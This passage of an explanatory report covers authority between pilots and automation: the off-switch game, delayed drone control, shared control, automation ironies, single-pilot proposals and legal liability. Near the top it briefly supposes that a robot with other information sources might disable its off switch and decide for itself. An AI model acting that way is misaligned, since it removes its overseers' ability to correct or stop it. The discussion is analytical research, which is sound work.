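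Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it could not then choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty increased its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the model as a game of incomplete information. Chance first sets the action's value, using probabilities both players know, and then only the human learns that value. This makes explicit how much the human's advantage depends on private information.

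Another reply is that the robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it learns and its uncertainty, σ, falls, even if what it has learned is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

The game fits some cockpit decisions better than others. When a machine proposes a diversion, the captain may know something about the passengers or the airport that the machine does not, so the machine can learn from a rejection. The game fits less well when Auto-GCAS pulls up for an unconscious pilot, because the goal is clear and the system cannot learn from the pilot's silence whether the pilot would want the manoeuvre.

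### Waiting for a delayed command

A remote pilot's answer may be useful but arrive late. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) models a drone that meets another aircraft while its radio link has a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. The drone can wait for the pilot or let its onboard system avoid the other aircraft.

They use a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice earns a reward and affects the probabilities of what happens next. The state includes the aircraft's relative positions and the other aircraft's speed and heading. Starting an avoiding manoeuvre earns 0, and waiting one more second earns:

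1 − min(1220/*h*, 122/*v*)

Here *h* is the predicted horizontal distance at the closest point and *v* is the vertical separation, both in metres. Waiting earns a positive reward if *h* exceeds 1,220 or *v* exceeds 122. The model chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight.

Tabassum and Bai used the solution to build a map of how long the drone could wait in each state. The times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds and were mostly between 5 and 10. They were shorter when the aircraft met head-on than when one overtook the other. The onboard system took over if the map gave less than four seconds or if it predicted a loss of safe separation.

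If a late command was still safe, the drone followed it. Otherwise, the software looked for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot had chosen, then for one in the same plane, horizontal or vertical, and finally for any safe manoeuvre. Tabassum and Bai tested this in 10,000 simulated encounters, with these results when the delay varied:

| | Without waiting | With the waiting map |
|---|---|---|
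| Times the onboard system took over because no command was available | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
| Received commands that the onboard system overrode | 7,564 | 0 |

The last row overstates the pilot's influence because blended commands do not count as overrides. With the map, the software replaced 68,019 unsafe commands with blended ones. Across the tests with waiting, about 84 percent of blended commands kept the pilot's plane and direction, and the rest kept only the plane.

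None of the simulations produced a near mid-air collision, but waiting slightly increased how often the aircraft were too close, from 0.016 percent of the sampled moments to about 0.019 percent with the map. Tabassum and Bai class both risks as "remote" per flight hour, but they calculate the hourly figure by dividing by the number of hours simulated, so a longer simulation would make the same risk look smaller.

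The pilot in these tests was also a software model of human responses. The experiment shows that a drone can often wait long enough to receive a command. It did not test whether real pilots' commands would make the encounters safer.

### Letting the pilot judge and the autopilot fly

Pilot and machine can also share control by doing different parts of the same task. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) studies this for failures that suddenly change how an aircraft responds. Its designs use the aircraft's "capacity for maneuver", how much further the control surfaces can move before they reach their limits.

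In the first design, the pilot takes over when changes in this capacity indicate a serious problem. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, used a joystick to keep a moving sphere inside a target on a laptop screen. After a severe simulated failure, a sound told them to take over. The researchers compared three timings, using the average tracking error and a measure of how much the error jumped around the failure:

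| Who controlled the aircraft | Tracking error | Jump in error |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | Not reported |
| Person, alerted immediately | 354 | 82 |
| Person, alerted after 1.1 seconds on the basis of capacity | 348 | 26 |
| Person, alerted after 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

Taking over helped at all three timings. The capacity-based alert gave the smoothest transfer, although its tracking error did not differ significantly from the immediate alert's. With a milder failure and only three participants, timing made little clear difference. The participants responded to a sound and did not have to notice the loss of capacity themselves, so the experiment tested when to alert pilots rather than how well they detect such a problem.

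The second design keeps the autopilot flying while the pilot supervises. The pilot adjusts a setting that moves the control surfaces away from their limits but makes the aircraft follow the commanded flight path less closely. The pilot can also estimate how badly the failure has weakened the controls, which helps the autopilot adapt.

Ten people tried this with a simulated F-16 that had two successive failures, which reduced its controls to 20 percent and then 15 percent of their normal effectiveness. With the participants' settings but no severity estimate, the increase in altitude error was 0.0051 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.10 for a similar autopilot with a fixed setting. Adding the severity estimate reduced the increase to 0.0036.

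These results suggest that a small human input can greatly improve an autopilot, but the comparison favoured the participants. The fixed autopilot used a setting of 50, while the participants could choose only from 1 to 20, so a better fixed setting might have narrowed the gap. Coloured lines and sounds also signalled each failure and its severity, and Eraslan and colleagues supplied the severity estimate automatically. The participants therefore did little of the diagnosis that the design would require of a pilot.

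### What the models leave out

All these models need probabilities that designers may not know. In the small model with *k* = 0.8, waiting is better by about 0.12 if *p* is 0.7, while acting is better by about 0.18 if *p* is 0.95. A designer who knows only that *p* is between 0.7 and 0.95 cannot tell whether the machine should wait or act. Testing can narrow the range, but mainly for common events.

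The design can also change the pilot's error rate, *e*. A machine that acts alone most of the time gives the pilot less practice, so the pilot loses skill and *e* rises. In the model, a higher *e* supports giving the machine still more authority, even if the pilot would have remained the better judge with regular practice. To capture this effect, designers would have to compare whole flying careers with and without the machine, rather than one decision at a time.

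The models also leave out accountability. They add up gains and losses without recording who made the decision or who must answer for it. If a computer wrongly stopped a take-off near V1 and the aircraft ran off the runway, the calculation might still show that giving the computer authority reduced the average loss. The pilot in command would still be legally responsible for the flight, even though the computer had made the most important decision.

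## Lower workload and the ability to oversee

Automation that does most of the flying can erode the skill and attention pilots need when they have to take back control. Experiments and accident investigations support much of this, though researchers disagree about how strongly it applies outside the laboratory. Regulators now face the problem in practice because manufacturers want to leave one pilot alone at the controls of an airliner for hours at a time.

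### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, she observed, but they leave people the tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The trouble builds up in stages:

1. Automation takes over the routine work.
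2. The operator practises less. Physical skills fade, and so does the ability to recall knowledge quickly, which depends on using it often.
3. The operator watches instead. But even motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.
4. Something goes wrong that the automation can't handle, and the operator has to take over. Because the situation is abnormal, this demands more skill than routine control did.
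5. The operator must first work out what is happening. Someone who had been controlling the process by hand would already know much of this.

A pilot may get little practice at flying by hand. For example, a hypothetical long-haul pilot who makes 50 flights a year, lands the aircraft on half of them and flies the last four minutes of each landing by hand gets 100 minutes of hand flying a year.

Bainbridge also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions as it made them. If the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the supervisor can only judge whether the results look reasonable. She added that the first people to supervise an automated plant may cope well because they learned the work by hand, which their successors will not have done. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the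 greatest investment in training.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested part of this argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They compared conditions by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of the work at a given stage of a task or takes on a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

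| As the degree of automation rose | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | Better |
| Workload while the automation worked | Lower |
| Awareness of the situation | Worse |
| Performance when the automation failed | Worse |

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In a cockpit, that is roughly the difference between showing the crew a map of the airports within reach and telling them which one to use.

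In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning challenged how widely this applies. They studied professional operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Unlike participants who have just learned a simple computer task, such operators know their plant well, work in crews and have several ways of finding out what the plant is doing.

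Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the study was not a proper test. They argued that it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack effect some support.

The reply weakens the nuclear study as evidence against the effect, but it doesn't show that the laboratory results apply to airline crews. A designer can reasonably expect some loss of awareness when a machine starts choosing actions. Measuring that loss in a particular cockpit requires tests with trained pilots, including tests in which the automation fails.

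### Hands, thoughts and wandering attention

Airline pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

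Haslbeck and Hoermann reported less reassuring results about physical skill in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 airline pilots fly a manual instrument approach in a simulator. Pilots on long-haul fleets, who get little recent practice, flew less accurately than those on short-haul fleets. The two studies are compatible if "mostly intact" can include some loss of accuracy, since a pilot who flies less precisely may still be able to land safely by hand.

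In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) interrupted 18 airline pilots in a 747 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50 to 27 percent, while thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29 to 56 percent. Designers hope for this shift, but when everything was going to plan, 21 percent of thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7 percent when the flight was going badly.

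In the skills study, pilots who let their minds wander more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Daydreaming may erode skill, but pilots who are less sure of the work may also find it harder to concentrate on. The finding suggests that two pilots with the same number of hours on an automated aircraft may have had very different amounts of mental practice.

### What investigators found in service

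The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), made up of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, studied how crews manage the flight path of modern airliners. It reported to the FAA that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. Over 60 percent of the accident reports it reviewed identified a manual handling error as a factor. These errors tended to occur alongside difficulty taking over from automation and a poor understanding of what it was doing.

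That percentage does not show how many of the errors came from lost skill. The working group's definition of manual handling covered wrong flap settings and missed taxiways as well as poor flying. Almost every group it interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines do not usually collect such data.

The group also looked at ordinary flights, using audits in which observers record how crews deal with problems. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had first entered in the flight management system. Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 percent of normal flights, but a factor in only 15 percent of the accidents reviewed. Crews were handling most malfunctions without serious trouble, which accident statistics largely leave out. Looking only at pilot errors therefore makes removing pilots seem safer than it is.

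### Air France 447

Control can return to a crew quickly, as it did on Air France Flight 447, the A330 that lost its stall protection over the Atlantic. The flight had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with three pilots, who took turns resting. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the captain had been out of the cockpit for about eight minutes when the airspeed readings failed and the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet.

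The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft had climbed steeply and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot kept pulling back for most of that time.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The nose was high, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute, and his two colleagues could not explain why. Less than three minutes later, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

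When the airspeed readings failed, the crew needed to hold a known pitch attitude and thrust setting until the readings returned. But neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude or for flying by hand there, where the controls respond differently and the margin above a stall is smaller. They had almost no chance to learn on ordinary flights, because the autopilot flies the cruise.

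The stall warning made diagnosis harder. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, so lowering the nose seemed to have triggered it.

The accident closely fits Bainbridge's account, but lost skill explains only part of it, because the co-pilots had never been taught high-altitude handling. The sudden handover left a surprised crew with little time to correct the first mistake. It did not make the crash inevitable, since other crews on similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings and kept control.

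### When the machine returns too much at once

A crew can also struggle when the aircraft remains controllable and there is plenty of time. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a review for NASA by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), describes how the crew spent more than 90 minutes working through alerts about fuel, hydraulics, brakes, electrical power and flight controls. The alerting system often directed them to repeat actions, even as leaking fuel put the aircraft further out of balance.

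The pilots eventually stopped following the list and asked which systems still worked. They used this to plan the landing, and they landed safely. The alerting system had detected the individual failures but could not assess their combined effect. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, so some could work on the alerts while others watched the flight and questioned decisions.

American Airlines Flight 1400, an older MD-82, had an engine fire after leaving St. Louis in 2007. Its two pilots interrupted the engine fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were returning. This delayed important steps, including cutting off fuel to the burning engine, and contributed to the failure of other systems. A low average workload across flights would not have helped them, so a crew must be large enough, or the assistance good enough, to handle the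 busiest few minutes.

### The case for one pilot in the cruise

Manufacturers propose to reduce the flight crew in two steps. In the first, called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would sleep during parts of the cruise while the other flew alone. The second would allow a single pilot for the whole flight. The first step would let airlines use fewer pilots on long routes, where flights now carry extra pilots so that two can always be at the controls, apart from short breaks.

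*Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, from Forbes' Bosnian edition, sets out the case for airliners with one pilot. Supporters argue that little usually happens in the cruise, and that fewer pilots would lower costs and ease staff shortages. Airliner crews have also shrunk before. In the 1950s a cockpit could hold a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots, and machines gradually took over the work of the other three.

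Supporters can also point to controlled rest, in which one pilot naps in the cockpit. European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. During that time, one person is already watching the aircraft. The new proposal would extend the period to between 120 and 150 minutes and make it a regular way to staff the flight.

The history of smaller crews only partly supports the proposal. When airlines removed the navigator, two pilots remained to check the new navigation equipment and each other. Removing one of these two also removes the cross-check. If one pilot misses 10 percent of errors and a second independently catches 90 percent of those, only 1 percent get through. If both misunderstand the situation in the same way and the second catches only half, 5 percent get through, which is still half as many as with one pilot. The value of a second pilot therefore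 depends on how independently the two think.

### What NASA measured

*An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) reports a motion-simulator study in which NASA and the FAA compared crews of different sizes. Airline pilots flew normal flights and flights with system failures in one of three arrangements: two pilots throughout, one pilot with a resting colleague who could return, or one pilot alone.

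Single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and pilots rated safety and performance significantly lower. But pilots overcame the failures in every arrangement. Supporters of smaller crews can fairly cite that result, since the cockpit had no special equipment for a single pilot.

A set of simulated failures is still a modest test, because an airline needs its crews to succeed in all but a tiny fraction of emergencies and a simulator study can try only a few. The pilots also knew they were in an experiment and had not spent months getting used to quiet flights alone. The higher workload matters because it leaves pilots less capacity to handle a second problem.

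### Why equivalent safety was not shown

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a larger study to find out whether flying with one pilot during cruise could be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study sleepiness, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator for normal flights and failures.

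Much of the difficulty arose when the second pilot returned from an interrupted rest. Crews had trouble working as a team again, partly because the returning pilot had been asleep and partly from having been out of the loop for so long. The pilot flying had to explain the situation while dealing with whatever had interrupted the rest. Planned handovers raised no particular concerns, though few people took part in that experiment.

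Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, created another problem. The experiment found no effect on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, but earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. Most participants found it hard to follow a procedure that kept the newly woken pilot out of the work for a fixed period. They considered this especially unrealistic when the sleeper was the pilot in command, who would still have final authority but be temporarily unfit to use it.

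EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as two pilots. It named five main areas of concern:

- monitoring for pilot incapacitation
- fatigue and drowsiness
- sleep inertia
- cross-checks between pilots
- physiological needs, including toilet breaks

This conclusion is narrower than a finding that the proposal is unsafe. Rutten and colleagues could not assess some of the systems meant to support handovers because manufacturers had not supplied the details, and a better cockpit might change the conclusion. But those who want to remove a safeguard can reasonably be expected to show that its replacement works, and missing details are not evidence that it does.

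IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further, doubting that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. It argues that automation should make a two-pilot crew safer. IFALPA has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but its concerns overlap with EASA's. The medical commentary *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) also questions whether sensors can reliably detect an incapacitated pilot, a weakness that existing systems for unresponsive pilots share.

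EASA now plans to introduce and evaluate new cockpit technology with two pilots still on board. A future "smart cockpit" might reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and its record on ordinary flights would show whether it improved safety. This protects passengers during the trial but leaves a gap in the evidence, because a system that works well with two alert pilots may work differently when one is asleep.

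### The Citation exemptions

In September 2026 the FAA ended exemptions that for more than 40 years had allowed pilots to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although regulations required two pilots. Training providers held the exemptions and endorsed individual pilots to use them. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives several reasons for the withdrawal.

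A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device and improper checks of pilots, some with falsified records. Of 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get an extension. The FAA also objected to the arrangement itself because training providers had no continuing contact with the pilots they had endorsed, so a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended.

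The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that the exempted Citations, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar jets certified for one pilot. The agency cited two recent fatal accidents as well, though investigators had not yet determined the cause of either.

One weakness of the accident comparison is that the FAA based the rate on the number of aircraft rather than the hours they flew, as AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* points out. If each exempted jet flew twice as many hours as each jet in the other group, the two groups would have the same rate per hour. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison cannot show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented. The difference in rates might come from the aircraft, the training or the kind of flying.

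Two industry groups asked for a 90-day pause and the underlying data, according to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, agreed in late October to continue the discussion. Ideas included extra training and approved aircraft modifications, but the FAA had not changed its policy.

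The case therefore provides little evidence about whether automation can replace an airline co-pilot, but clearer evidence about supervision of the rules. An exemption may rely on required training and checks to be safe, and it loses that protection if nobody makes sure they happen. An airline would keep closer track of its pilots than these training providers did, but it would also have a financial reason to use the smaller crew as often as the rules allowed.

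### Practising the right skills

The most direct way for pilots to keep their manual flying skills is to use them. The 2013 working group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise manual flight, test it in training and write policies that support it. One operator was already adding a simulator session for every pilot and encouraging more hand flying.

Hand flying a quiet approach gives pilots practice at controlling the aircraft, but they do little of the thinking if the displays still show the route and the exact pitch and bank to fly. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the thinking needs practice more than the manual control does. An occasional simulator flight without the map or guidance cues would provide that practice. Simulators are also the sensible place to practise high-altitude failures, since crews cannot safely rehearse them with passengers aboard.

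The manual exercises that pilots practise also need to change. Trainers told the working group that pilots often repeat the same familiar ones, which may not reveal their underlying skill. A pilot who expects an engine failure at a particular moment learns the drill but gets little practice at recognising an unexpected problem. The group considered training in pitch and power for sensor failures very effective. The Air France co-pilots had not received this training for high altitude.

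### Giving the pilot real work

*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tests a way to keep a pilot involved during a flight, which practice between flights does not do. Participants flew a simple simulation and had to notice when the automation monitoring the engines failed. They did this poorly for the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more automation failures than participants who had left the task to the automation throughout.

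The experiment supports giving pilots short periods of real work more than giving them extra buttons to press. Pilots can tap a screen every few minutes without thinking about the flight. To compare the remaining fuel with the plan, or to choose an emergency airport as the aircraft moves along its route, they must use information that would matter in a failure.

In his Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, Reitsma (2025) applied a similar idea to smaller crews. He proposed automating much of the work of configuring aircraft systems after a failure, so that the pilot could concentrate on where to fly. He estimated that automation could carry out 39 percent of all checklist items. In his design, the pilot reviewed the steps, then either told the system to perform them or did them by hand.

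In tests, the automated checklist saved about as much time as Reitsma had predicted, and pilots' decisions were no worse than with the ordinary checklist. But the time saved did not by itself improve their judgement, and with both versions they made decisions without fully understanding some hazards or operating rules.

Reitsma then built displays that showed how a failure or bad weather limited where an aircraft could go. Thirty-two airline pilots used them in four scenarios. With existing displays, pilots had trouble turning weather warnings, written as lists of coordinates, into areas on a map. The new displays drew the areas directly. Pilots became more involved in replanning and made better-informed decisions, though not necessarily faster ones.

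The same displays led to some over-reliance. Pilots sometimes avoided a colour-coded airport or area without knowing what was wrong with it. The display was meant to analyse information and leave the choice to the pilot, but a strong enough colour can work like a recommendation. Onnasch and colleagues' boundary between analysing and choosing may therefore be less clear in practice. Pilots could check the reason for each colour, but Reitsma warns that this might use up the time the automated checklist had saved.

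He concluded that the designs might improve the work of one- or two-pilot crews but could never fully replace a highly experienced crew member.

### Help that changes with workload

A machine could also leave more work with the pilot during quiet parts of the flight and take some of it back in an emergency. This fits the evidence on attention, since the pilot would practise while there was time to spare. But the machine would then change the division of work when the pilot has the least attention to notice the change.

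Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, explored how an assistant system might help the remaining pilot when an engine problem coincides with the other pilot's incapacitation. Their prototype displayed each checklist item with a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds, then performed the item unless the pilot stopped it. Four professional pilots evaluated the prototype in a simulator.

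The pilots thought the assistant should handle checklist actions and leave the larger decisions to them. They considered switching off an engine too serious for the assistant to do alone. They also disliked its spoken commentary, because it could cover other sounds and delay urgent tasks. The study had only four participants, which is enough to identify problems in a design but too few to show that the assistant makes a flight safer.

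The system acts when its countdown ends unless the pilot vetoes the action, so an overloaded pilot may let a wrong action through. That risk matters least for routine steps such as setting a radio frequency, and handing those steps to the system would let the pilot concentrate on the engine switch.

### Teamwork instead of supervision

Amy Pritchett proposes designing the person and machine as a team, instead of having the person supervise the machine. Good human crews are a model for this. Mosier and colleagues write that members of effective teams, among other things, share an understanding of the task, watch each other's performance and step in to help. In a cockpit designed this way, the machine would explain its plan early, warn the pilot when it is approaching its limits and hand over work in manageable pieces.

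The Air France autopilot could not have kept flying normally without reliable airspeed. A better-designed system might still have displayed "airspeed unreliable" beside a safe pitch and thrust setting as the autopilot disconnected. On the Qantas A380, such a system might have grouped the alerts by their effect on the landing. Both changes would make it easier for the pilot to take back the difficult work, without giving the machine final authority.

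Calling a machine a teammate does not solve Bainbridge's problem if the machine does all the interesting work and merely keeps the pilot informed. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh offer a more exact test in *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* (2014). They look for tasks that the machine has authority to perform while a person remains responsible for the result. Each such mismatch creates monitoring work that the designer may not have counted.

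Designers can reduce these mismatches by giving pilots authority over the decisions they must answer for and enough of the underlying work to understand those decisions. Some mismatches will remain because a computer may be better at holding an altitude or flying through fog. Workload calculations for those tasks should include the time and attention pilots need to supervise the computer, even on flights when they never touch the controls.

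## Who is responsible, in law and in practice

The pilot in command is legally responsible for a flight even while software is moving the controls. But after an accident, someone else may bear the heaviest legal costs, as Boeing did after the 737 MAX crashes. The European Union's aviation regulator proposes to keep people accountable for AI as long as they can override it, but has not settled who is responsible when nobody can.

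### How blame reaches the pilot

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is Air France 447, where much of the blame fell on the pilots. Other critics call pilots "legal sponges" because they absorb liability for other people's design choices.

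The pilot is easy to blame for an accident because the law already makes the pilot responsible for the flight. The pilot's actions are also the last ones before the accident, and the flight recorders store them second by second. The decisions behind the software may have been made ten years earlier and divided among hundreds of engineers. It is easier to show that a pilot pushed the controls the wrong way than to show which engineer should have foreseen that mistake.

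The lawsuits over the 1994 Nagoya crash partly fit this pattern. Investigators found causes in both the crew's actions and the aircraft's design, but in 2003 the Nagoya District Court ordered China Airlines to pay about 5 billion yen and rejected the families' claims against Airbus. However, the airline was responsible for more than its pilots' actions, since it had postponed Airbus's modification to the autopilot.

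A broader version of the criticism applies to every flight, including the safe ones. Pilots have final authority on paper, but automation now makes many of the decisions and has eroded the skills pilots would need to take over. One proposed remedy is to divide responsibility between the pilots and the technology. But a computer can't pay damages or lose a licence, so its share would have to pass to its manufacturer or operator, or nobody would bear it. Airlines might also train pilots less if pilots were responsible for less, which would erode their skills further. The alternative is to give pilots control that matches their responsibility, with cockpits that let them develop and use a practical feel for the aircraft, including in situations the designers did not represent in the software.

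### What one answerable person is good for

Keeping one person answerable also helps to prevent accidents. A captain who must answer for the flight has a reason to refuse a damaged aircraft, even when the airline wants it to leave on time. In an emergency, the crew and the controllers know whose decision stands. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines, controllers offered runways at LaGuardia and Teterboro. The captain judged that he could not reach them and landed on the Hudson River without having to get anyone's agreement.

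A single commander on each aircraft does not settle every conflict, as the Überlingen collision shows.

The court cases that followed two TCAS conflicts also differed in whom they held responsible. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the air traffic control company, of negligent homicide for the Überlingen collision. The controller who had been working alone that night was already dead, killed in 2004 by a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision. In Japan, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two controllers in 2010 for the near-collision of the two Japan Airlines aircraft.

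Having a pilot who can make decisions during the flight makes flying safer, even if that pilot does not bear all the blame afterwards. Heavy blame can make flying more dangerous, because crews who fear prosecution have a reason to hide their mistakes. Confidential reporting systems such as NASA's depend on crews being willing to describe what they did wrong.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

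Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers, proposed a way to tell whether people really control an automated system. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: its behaviour can be traced to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

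Alpha protection normally meets the tracking condition, because everyone involved wants the nose to come down when the wing is about to stall. It failed that condition on the A321 that descended near Pamplona in 2014. It lowered the nose although the aircraft was not stalling, and it did not respond to the pilots' good reason for stopping the descent.

Tracing was also weak. The pilots knew they were responsible for the flight, but normal training had not prepared them for frozen sensors that could trigger the protection. Airbus's engineers understood the software better but sent operators the remedy only after the flight. Their warning improved tracing for later crews, who now knew about the danger and the switches that would stop it. Tracking did not improve, because the same software would still respond to false readings.

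Neither condition requires the pilot to fly by hand. Auto-GCAS can meet both while the pilot is unconscious, if it pulls up when any pilot would want it to and its designers understand its limits. This is an advantage over simply requiring a human "in the loop", who may be unable to change anything. But tracing needs only one suitable person, who may be an engineer, so a system could meet both conditions while the pilot is still blamed. To protect the pilot, the law would also have to place responsibility on the person to whom the failure traces.

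### How the law divides liability

Liability means a legal duty to pay or to accept some other penalty. It often falls on several parties at once:

| Party | Usual basis for liability | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Negligence or a breach of the flying rules | The employer usually pays the damages, but the pilot can lose a licence or face charges |
| Airline | The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel | Above a fixed sum, the airline can escape by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault |
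| Manufacturer | A defective design or a missing warning | The families must connect the defect to the accident |
| Regulator | Negligence in approving or supervising the aircraft | American law protects many such judgements from lawsuits |

Under the treaty, a family has to prove only its loss to recover up to roughly $200,000 per passenger. It does not have to prove whether the pilot or the software caused the crash. The airline can then try to recover money from the manufacturer. This rule removes one reason to blame the crew, at least for smaller claims.

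Regulators get some of their legal protection from a 1984 decision, *United States v. Varig Airlines*. The Supreme Court held that families and airlines could not sue the American government over how closely the FAA chose to check an aircraft design.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures. Pilots did miss or only partly complete some steps, but Boeing had not told crews how MCAS worked.

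The civil cases placed more responsibility on Boeing. In November 2021, the company accepted liability for compensating the families of the people killed in the Ethiopian crash and agreed not to blame anyone else. The families gave up punitive damages, which are awarded to punish a defendant rather than to compensate for losses. Boeing settled most of the claims before trial. In November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant, in the first case to reach a verdict.

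The criminal case took several turns:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, then deferred the case in return for about $2.5 billion and promises of reform |
| March 2022 | A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, of fraud |
| May 2024 | Prosecutors said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement |
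| July 2024 | Boeing agreed to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismissed the case, and victims' families asked an appeals court to revive it |

Most of the $2.5 billion went to airlines that had bought the aircraft. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, and $500 million went to the victims' families. When O'Connor dismissed the case, he wrote that he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but that he did not have the power to refuse it.

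Prosecutors charged Boeing with misleading the FAA, not with causing the deaths. The company misled the agency about MCAS while it was deciding what training pilots needed. As a result, the manuals left the system out, so the case was about information that pilots needed to use their authority.

Forkner was the only individual to stand trial, and his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat for others at Boeing and the FAA. If they were right, the employee who deals with the regulator can become a crumple zone within a company, taking the blame for decisions by engineers and managers.

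The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about any system that moves the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. Manufacturers can face penalties for withholding it.

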